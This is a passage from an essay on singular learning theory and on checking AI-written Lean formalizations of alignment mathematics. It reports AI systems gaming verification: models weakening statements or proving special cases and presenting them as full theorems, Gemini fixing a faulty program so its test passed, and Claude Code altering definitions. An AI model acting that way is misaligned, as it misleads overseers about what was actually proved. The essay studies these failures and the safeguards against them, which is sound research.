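and the prior times the factor by which g changes volumes is a positive function times |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) in any chart, and m is the largest number of variables that reach it in a single chart.

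For example, a² + b² isn't a monomial. Substituting a = u and b = uv, with v between −1 and 1, turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|. The factor 1 + v² is at least 1, so it doesn't affect the exponents. Then k = 1 and h = 1, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. This chart covers the points where |b| ≤ |a|, and swapping a and b covers the rest. Such a substitution is called a blow-up. Complicated functions need long sequences of blow-ups, and the hard part of Hironaka's theorem is showing that some finite sequence is always enough.

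The proof then uses the zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)ᶻ φ(w) dw. For K = a²b² on the unit square, ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)², which becomes infinite at z = −1/2. This is a pole of order 2 because the factor 2z + 1 is squared. In general, the largest pole of ζ is at −λ and has order m. An inverse Mellin transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, converts the pole into the volume of nearly optimal parameters. The definition of ζ doesn't involve charts, so λ doesn't depend on the choice of resolution.

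The noise comes last. Write s = √(nK(w)). The excess loss on the actual sample is s² − sξ, where ξ is a random quantity that depends on w and whose typical size doesn't grow with n. If |ξ| is at most B everywhere, then sB ≤ s²/2 + B²/2, so the excess loss lies between

s²/2 − B²/2 and 3s²/2 + B²/2.

At worst, then, the noise has the same effect as replacing n with n/2 or 3n/2 and adding a constant, which changes the free energy by a bounded amount.

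Proving that B exists and that its average square is bounded requires controlling ξ for all w at once, which is a problem about empirical processes. Near the best parameters, ξ is a ratio of two quantities that both go to zero. The proof needs Hironaka's theorem a second time because in the resolved coordinates these quantities share a monomial factor that cancels.

People often go on to derive the expected error on new data, which is about λ/n if the model can match the true distribution. This error equals the average increase in free energy from n samples to n + 1, minus the entropy S. *DSLT 2* informally treats the increase as a derivative, a step that a proof assistant would reject because a bounded remainder in the free energy formula can still change by much more than 1/n from one sample to the next. Watanabe's theory has a separate result for the expected error on new data, with its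 own term for fluctuations in the posterior.

### The monomial integral and the finite case

The monomial integral is ready to check, but it has to be stated carefully. David Kewei Lin's *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning* starts from a version on lecture slides that integrates over all nonnegative values of the variables. That integral is infinite for exp(−Nxy), and Lin traces the problem to a missing hypothesis that the region is closed and bounded. A faithful statement also has to require C > 0, because in Lean the infinite integral would be 0 and this case of the slide's claim would hold with C = 0.

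Boundaries also need care, because the exponent depends on the shape of the region as well as the function. Shaowei Lin computes the exponent for xy² on two small triangles that meet at the origin, and gets 2/3 on the one with x ≤ y and 1/2 on the one with y ≤ x.

Shaowei Lin also states Watanabe's theorem for data with finitely many possible values and a model that can match the true distribution. This would be the best place to start a formalization, because the noise is then a finite sum and the bound B follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The printed version allows the model to give probability zero to an outcome that can occur. In that case K is infinite on paper, but Lean's conventions for log 0 and division by zero make it finite. If both outcomes of a coin toss have probability 1/2 and the model is certain of heads, a direct translation gives K = −0.35, which is below the 0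 of a perfect model. Assuming that all the model's probabilities are positive would fix this.

### Is Hironaka's theorem in Lean?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Lean proof of Watanabe's theorem or of the real analytic version of Hironaka's theorem that it uses, but related results are coming out quickly.

On December 6, Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, posted about 4.5 million lines of Lean from an anonymous sender. The code proves resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic. In positive characteristic, adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. This never happens with the real numbers, which have characteristic zero, the case Watanabe needs. One of the accompanying files is about quasi-excellent schemes, which include characteristic zero, so the code may cover more than the announcement describes. Bhatt and Kollár confirmed that the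 code compiles, but had only glanced at the explanations, which a language model wrote. Xena's advice to test what AI-generated code proves before relying on its headline claim seems sensible for any code this long.

Much of the background is also available in Lean. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) announced a 16-million-line version of a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry, and *Projective blowups* (2026) has its own Lean code for blow-ups. Both works use schemes, the algebraic language of modern geometry, so someone would still have to carry the results over to real analytic functions and manifolds.

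That last step could be smaller for many models. Shaowei Lin proves that when the data take finitely many values, K can be replaced by the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If the model's probabilities are polynomials in the parameters, so is this sum, and an algebraic version of Hironaka's theorem might be enough.

The length of the proof shouldn't be a problem. Hironaka's original takes about 200 pages, according to *A Game for the Resolution of Singularities* (2010), which counts at least nine proofs in characteristic zero, but *Simple Hironaka resolution in characteristic zero* gives a much shorter one. For comparison, *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) followed an entire monograph.

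### Taking resolution as a hypothesis

Nobody has to wait for Hironaka's theorem, because a Lean version could assume that the loss has a resolution:

```
theorem free_energy (M : DiscreteModel) (hM : M.Assumptions)
    (res : Resolution M.K M.prior) :
    ∃ B : ℝ, ∀ n : ℕ, 2 ≤ n →
      |M.meanFreeEnergy n - n * M.bestLoss
        - res.lam * log n
        + (res.mult - 1) * log (log n)| ≤ B
```

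`hM` stands for the other hypotheses, and `res` is a resolution of this model's excess loss, with its charts and exponents. `res.lam` and `res.mult` are λ and m. The last four lines state that the average free energy differs from the formula by at most some B that doesn't depend on n.

Using the theorem requires supplying `res`. This is trivial for a²b², which is already a monomial, while a² + b² requires the blow-up above. Watanabe lists many models whose learning coefficients are known, including deep linear networks and mixtures of normal distributions. Where an explicit resolution is available, Lean could check the whole result without Hironaka's theorem. Once Hironaka's theorem is in Lean, it would supply `res` for every model.

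Adding Hironaka's theorem as an axiom would also work. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers that AI has translated into Lean, has a ledger of such "megatheorems". According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026), the collection contains 27,939 papers, and megatheorems enter as extra axioms, which the project records for each paper. The risk is stating the axiom wrongly. An axiom that allowed any smooth prior, for instance, would be false and would undermine every proof that used it. If an explicit hypothesis about one model were wrong, it would affect only that model.

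| Claim | Grade | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The monomial integral on a bounded box | Ready to check | Require C > 0 |
| The formula for data with finitely many values, given a resolution | Ready to check | Define a resolution and exclude zero probabilities |
| The full formula | Waiting on libraries | Formalize real analytic resolution and use the stronger hypotheses on φ and f |
| An exact posterior average recovers λ as n grows | Waiting on libraries | The same |
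| Sampling near a trained network recovers its λ | Underspecified | Specify the neighbourhood, the sampler and how long it runs |
| Changes in λ explain stages of training | Informal | Relate training to the Bayesian posterior |

### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can resolve the loss of a large network by hand, so researchers estimate λ. Watanabe proved that the average total loss is about nL(w₀) + λ log n if the parameters come from a flattened posterior, which raises each parameter's likelihood to the power 1/log n. Subtracting nL(w₀), the total loss at the best parameter, from this average and dividing by log n gives an estimate of λ.

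The estimate can be noticeably off even with perfect sampling. For a²b² on the unit square with n = 1,000,000 data points, ignoring noise in the data, it is 0.42 instead of 0.5. The multiplicity causes this bias, which shrinks only like 1/log n.

In 2023 Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei adapted the method to a single trained network. Their version uses noisy gradient steps to draw samples close to the trained parameters. For a large network the steps can cover only a small part of the neighbourhood, and the result depends on settings such as the step size. Watanabe's theorem is about an exact average, so it doesn't bound the error of such a run.

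### Stages of training

Different regions of a network's parameter space can have different learning coefficients. Watanabe divides the prior into local pieces and shows that, up to an error of order log log n, the total free energy is the smallest of the local ones. The posterior can therefore jump from one region to another as data accumulate.

Suppose region A contains the best parameters and has λ = 10, while region B has λ = 4 but an extra loss of 0.01 per sample. At 1,000 samples, the terms that differ add up to 69 for A and 38 for B, so the posterior favours B, the simpler but less accurate region. At 10,000 samples, they add up to 92 for A and 137 for B, so the posterior favours A. The switch happens at about 5,100 samples.

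Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ repeatedly while training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and used the estimates to divide training into stages. The alignment claim is that such estimates can show when a network acquires new internal structure, perhaps including structure its developers would not want. Watanabe considers the jumps a problem for alignment as well, because they make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

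The theorem doesn't establish this claim. Its formula has a variable for the number of samples, n, but none for training time. Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which follows one path through parameter space, whereas the posterior is a distribution over the whole space. *DSLT 2* cites evidence that the two often favour similar solutions, but calls a formal account of the relationship a key open problem. The estimates may still be useful for monitoring, but this has to be shown by experiment.

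### Are real networks singular?

Some researchers object that real networks aren't singular in the sense the theorem needs, because a tiny change in the loss can remove exact flatness. For example, adding 10⁻⁶a² to a loss of a⁴ gives the minimum a little curvature, which makes the model regular and raises λ from 1/4 to 1/2. But the a⁴ term controls the volume until there are around 10¹² samples, so an estimate from fewer samples still gives about 1/4, and no one could measure the change.

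When λ is large, getting close to the limit can also take an impractical number of samples. For example, a model with 1,000 parameters between −1 and 1 and loss a₁²/2 + a₂²/4 + a₃²/8 + …, where each coefficient is half the previous one, has λ = 500. At a million samples, only the first 20 or so parameters matter, and the estimate is about 10. It wouldn't come close to 500 before 10³⁰⁰ samples. Networks with smooth activation functions can behave similarly, because the finer details of their output contribute less and less to the loss.

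One reply is that exact flatness is built into many networks. In the original transformer design, the attention scores depend only on the product of two matrices, called query and key. Each 64-dimensional attention head therefore has 64² = 4,096 directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the output. So the classical assumption does fail. But this redundancy is the same in every region where the matrices have full rank, so it can't explain why the posterior would concentrate in one such region rather than another.

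A better reply is to stop claiming that the estimates measure the theorem's λ. Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet showed in 2025 that the estimates are insensitive to patterns in the data below a certain strength, and that this threshold depends on the sampling temperature. On this view, an estimate describes a simplified loss with the weak patterns removed. This narrows the gap between theory and practice, but it concedes most of the objection. The volume of parameters whose loss is within a given distance of the best loss is well defined whether or not a network is singular, so it can still be worth measuring. But the free-energy formula doesn't guarantee that its limiting value is relevant to networks of realistic size.

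## What a passing check leaves unsettled

After Lean's kernel accepts a file for one of these theorems, readers still have to find out what the file proves. The formal statement may differ from the theorem on paper, the proof may rest on unexamined axioms, or the checker may have a bug. When AI systems write the file, a wrong statement seems by far the most likely of these problems.

### Proving something easier

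A weaker statement is usually easier to prove, so a system that succeeds whenever Lean accepts its file has an incentive to weaken the statement. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that write mathematical proofs, reports that models sometimes changed a quantifier, added an assumption, or proved a special case and presented it as the whole theorem. In a software example from the LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an early version of Gemini was asked to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. It corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that the test passed.

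A formal statement can also differ from the intended problem by accident. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, recount how the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version of problem 124 on a well-known list of Paul Erdős's open problems. Until then, nobody had noticed that this version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended.

A case closer to alignment theory comes from a Lean library of learning theory. The theorem concerns a running total of random steps, each averaging zero given everything known before it. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *LeanReviewBench* that an early formal version also required each step to be known in advance. A step that is already known and averages zero must be zero, so the theorem covered only totals that never change. The project later fixed this in a revision whose title mentions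 "vacuity".

One of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 requires a two-dimensional complex (a shape built from triangles), but its Lean version leaves out the requirement, a difference recorded in the accompanying notes. The catalogue of Lean files for the same release includes a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, point out that the catalogue lists its own review status as unchecked. Someone who sees only that the files compile would miss both warnings.

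### Detecting unfaithful statements

Qiu and colleagues measured how well language models catch these differences. They collected 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects and gave the models each statement, the informal claim it was meant to express and the project's relevant definitions. Of these statements, 110 were unfaithful, a rate far above normal because the group searched the projects' revision histories for mistakes. The most common fault, in 48 of the 110, was a difference in the hypotheses or in the objects the claim applies to.

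The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, missed 21 of the unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 12 faithful ones. With a longer prompt for a structured comparison, it missed only 8 but wrongly flagged 39. These figures may be too favourable, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference labels and a person decided only the cases it marked as uncertain. A mistake made by both models could therefore count as a correct answer.

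A correct verdict can also come with a wrong explanation. In one case the source required a finite integral domain, a number system with subtraction, but the Lean version also allowed systems without subtraction. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly rejected the Lean version for other reasons, but wrote that this difference didn't matter because every such system can be made into a field. The numbers 0 and 1 with the rule 1 + 1 = 1 are a counterexample, since nothing added to 1 gives 0.

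Older models raised many more false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known labels. It found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct. Explaining an error is harder than noticing one. *FormalRx* (2026) sorts errors into 28 categories. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 1* (Vu, Nguyen and Luong, 2026) describes an entry in a contest based on FormalRx. The entry had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 0.73 for judging whether a statement was faithful, but its overall score was 0.34 once the contest also counted correcting, locating and classifying the errors.

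Lean can expose some mistakes in formal statements. If a problem has one numerical answer and Lean accepts a proof that it is 3 and another that it is 5, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses this test, which flagged 1.8 percent of the problems formalized by GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.4 percent of those formalized by weaker models with downloadable weights. Among the weaker models' statements for which Lean accepted any answer, the test flagged about 12 percent. Two AI judges had both rated 17 of the 225 flagged statements faithful, and reversed those ratings only after being told that Lean had accepted two answers.

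Theorems in alignment theory rarely have a numerical answer, but a similar test works for them. When several AI agents report that a statement looks false, the pipeline in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* tries to prove its negation. For a theorem with many hypotheses, one can also try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. Neither test catches a formal statement that is true and has consistent hypotheses but doesn't express the intended theorem.

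### Axioms and hypotheses

A proof can also depend on an assumption that someone added along the way. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports that Claude, while formalizing a paper in Isabelle, assumed properties of a constant before defining it. Someone could have substituted an arbitrary term for the constant and derived a contradiction. Claude's proofs didn't do this, and Claude fixed the problem after reviewers pointed it out.

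In Lean, `#print axioms` exposes added axioms only if someone runs it and reads the output. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* makes this automatic for a project with 56 declarations. Each one has a test that records which axioms it is supposed to use, along these lines:

```
/-- info: 'main_result' depends on axioms:
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound] -/
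#guard_msgs in
#print axioms main_result
```

The text between `/--` and `-/` is the expected output, with the names of Lean's three standard axioms in brackets. `#guard_msgs` compares it with the actual output. If a later edit introduces a `sorry` or a new axiom, the two won't match and the build will fail. None of the 56 declarations uses a `sorry` or an axiom added by the project.

The list that `#print axioms` produces leaves out hypotheses, though. The project's main theorem is about a Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best by cooperating, but cooperating is risky if the others might not. It shows that a certain mechanism makes it safe for players to declare that they will cooperate, provided that an outside attestation reports their intentions truthfully. Because this condition is a hypothesis, the project states it separately, with one example that meets it and another that doesn't.

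More projects should include an example that meets the theorem's condition, to show that the theorem isn't vacuous, and one that fails it, to show that the condition excludes something. Li's safety condition for aligned AI would have failed the second part of this test, because every AI with complete preferences satisfies it.

### Errors in the checker

In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers fixed several errors that could have led the kernel to accept a false theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), some of these errors also affected Comparator unless the user ran an independent checker as well.

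An independent checker is a second program that applies the same rules to the same proof. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes one that can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official kernel. Two programs written separately are unlikely to have the same bug, so running both removes most of the risk of accepting an invalid proof, with little effort. Nobody has a comparably easy way to remove the risk that the formal statement differs in meaning from the original claim.

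### Separating the statement from the proof

The main safeguard is to have a person write or review the statement before any AI system starts on the proof, and then to prevent the system from changing the statement. Zhang and colleagues recommend this. They also suggest that when an agent keeps leaving `sorry` in the same place, people should recheck the statement as well as the proof.

Take the quantilizer theorem. The person who writes the target file would define `IsQuantilizer`, state the cost bound and put `sorry` in place of the proof. The same file should contain some sanity-check lemmas, which are simple consequences that ought to hold if the definition is right:

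```
theorem exists_quantilizer (h0 : ∀ a, 0 ≤ D a)
    (h1 : ∑ a, D a = 1) (hq : 0 < q) (hq1 : q ≤ 1) :
    ∃ Q, IsQuantilizer q D Q U := sorry

theorem eq_base (h1 : ∑ a, D a = 1)
    (h : IsQuantilizer 1 D Q U) : Q = D := sorry
```

The first lemma, `exists_quantilizer`, is that every base distribution D has a quantilizer. The second, `eq_base`, is that a quantilizer with q = 1 just imitates D. Suppose someone mistakenly writes the cap on probabilities as `D a * q` instead of `D a / q`. The cost bound is still provable for q between 0 and 1, and so is `eq_base`, because multiplying and dividing by 1 give the same result. But for q below 1, the probabilities can add up to at most q, so no quantilizer exists and nobody can prove `exists_quantilizer`, which would lead people to recheck the definition.

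Some systems already separate writing the statement from proving it. *Turing Agent* (2026) uses different AI agents for the two tasks and doesn't change the main statement after it passes review. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) requires the statement to stay byte-for-byte identical, allows only the three standard axioms, and repeats every check in a clean copy of the project. An agent can also flag a theorem as false and return it with reasons. This option seems important because an agent given a false theorem could otherwise succeed only by cheating.

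For proofs from someone who may not be trustworthy, the Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator, the tool that also checked the natural-latents proof. Its definition of a possibly malicious proof includes any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed. The user supplies a challenge file, which contains the statement with a `sorry`, and the other party supplies a solution file, which repeats the statement with a proof. Lean's *Comparator* then works as follows:

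1. It builds both files in a sandbox, so that code in the solution can't tamper with the rest of the computer, and exports the results to a simpler format.
2. It checks that the statement, and every definition the statement depends on, is the same in both files.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.
4. It runs the solution through Lean's kernel, and also through an independent kernel called nanoda if the user has turned on that option.

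The user must not compile the solution before running Comparator, because malicious code in it could alter the challenge file. Comparator also trusts the contents of the challenge file. Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) consider such files useful even without Comparator because they give everyone the same target, but note that the target may be wrong.

A challenge can also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, which is much riskier:

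```
def Safe (π : Policy) : Prop := sorry

theorem trained_is_safe : Safe trained := sorry
```

A solver could define every policy as safe, which would make the proof trivial, and Comparator would accept it. When a challenge lets the solver write a definition, Lean's documentation requires an additional check of that definition, possibly by a person.

A reader can ignore a proof that has passed the check. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that people need to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. This is often realistic. The statements that Qiu and colleagues collected depended on a median of 10 declarations within their own projects, counting the statement itself. But some depended on hundreds and two on more than 4,000, which nobody is likely to read with much care.

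### A proposal for alignment theory

The Manifund proposal to formalize AI safety mathematics would apply these safeguards. The applicant, a mathematician who would work alone, lists possible sources including John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, the nonprofit LawZero and MIRI's older papers on quantilizers and logical induction. For each result, the applicant would write a short article containing only definitions and statements, then a matching Lean target file with sanity-check lemmas. AI systems would write most of the proofs, and Comparator would check them against the target.

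The applicant has seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, and doubts that more capable systems can be trusted to write faithful statements. One weakness of the plan is that some target files would leave definitions open if other theorems in the file seemed to determine their meaning. Those files would need extra review, which Comparator can't provide.

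The proposal asked for between $7,000 for two months and $30,000 for six. Its page shows no bids, and as of December 2026 there is no sign that the project found funding elsewhere or produced any files. One of its optional ideas was to test how well people spot deliberately misleading formalizations. This would have been especially useful because the measurements above are all of language models.

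### Are proofs what the field lacks?

Resolution, a new nonprofit whose founders include Geoffrey Irving and Daniel Murfet, plans to pursue theory on a much larger scale. It hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to use AI systems for much of the research. Its founders argue that this research needs a filter, because AI agents can produce more claims than people can read and many of those claims will only look like progress. They consider a proof worth a thousand experiments for deciding which research directions to pursue. Lean served as this kind of filter for attempts to prove the natural-latents conjecture.

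The founders admit that their theories and proofs will be "toy", so experiments could always add confidence, even to a formal proof. They want to prove, for example, that a training method such as debate makes unsafe behaviour sufficiently rare given enough training and data. The proof would rest on assumptions about training that real neural networks may not satisfy, and the founders would then try to bring practice closer to those assumptions. Experiments could catch problems that a proof can't, as Guan and Hou's test of prover-estimator debate did.

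The best evidence for Resolution's view would be a theorem about a simple model that correctly predicted where a real training method fails. It would also help to know whether automated research with checked proofs is more reliable than automated research without them. *formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, another proposal on Manifund, describes a four-month pilot in the second half of 2026 to find where Lean-checked automated research works and where it fails. If checked theorems kept accumulating without changing how anyone trains a model, that would count against Resolution's approach.

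According to the formalization proposal, the field is short of good definitions and conjectures more than of proofs. For instance, researchers would like to prove that an AI system is safe, but they have no good mathematical definition of "safe". The natural-latents proof supports this view, since it took Lorell only about a month of experiments with language models. If that is typical, most of the difficulty lies in reaching a precise conjecture worth proving, and Lean helps much less with that.

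Resolution's founders partly agree. They say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that AI systems don't yet have the judgment of the best human researchers. They have also recruited people for this kind of work. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes projects on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory, and isn't sure how much AI will speed them up.

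Researchers could test the proposal author's view by writing the field's open conjectures as challenge files and offering prizes for proofs. If AI systems solved most of them within months and researchers carried on as before, then proofs were not what the field was missing. If most of the conjectures stayed open, or if the solutions changed what people worked on next, Resolution's emphasis on proof would look better. Separate groups could also define the same concept, such as deception, and then try to prove their definitions equivalent. Repeated failure would suggest that the field isn't yet ready for theorems about that concept.
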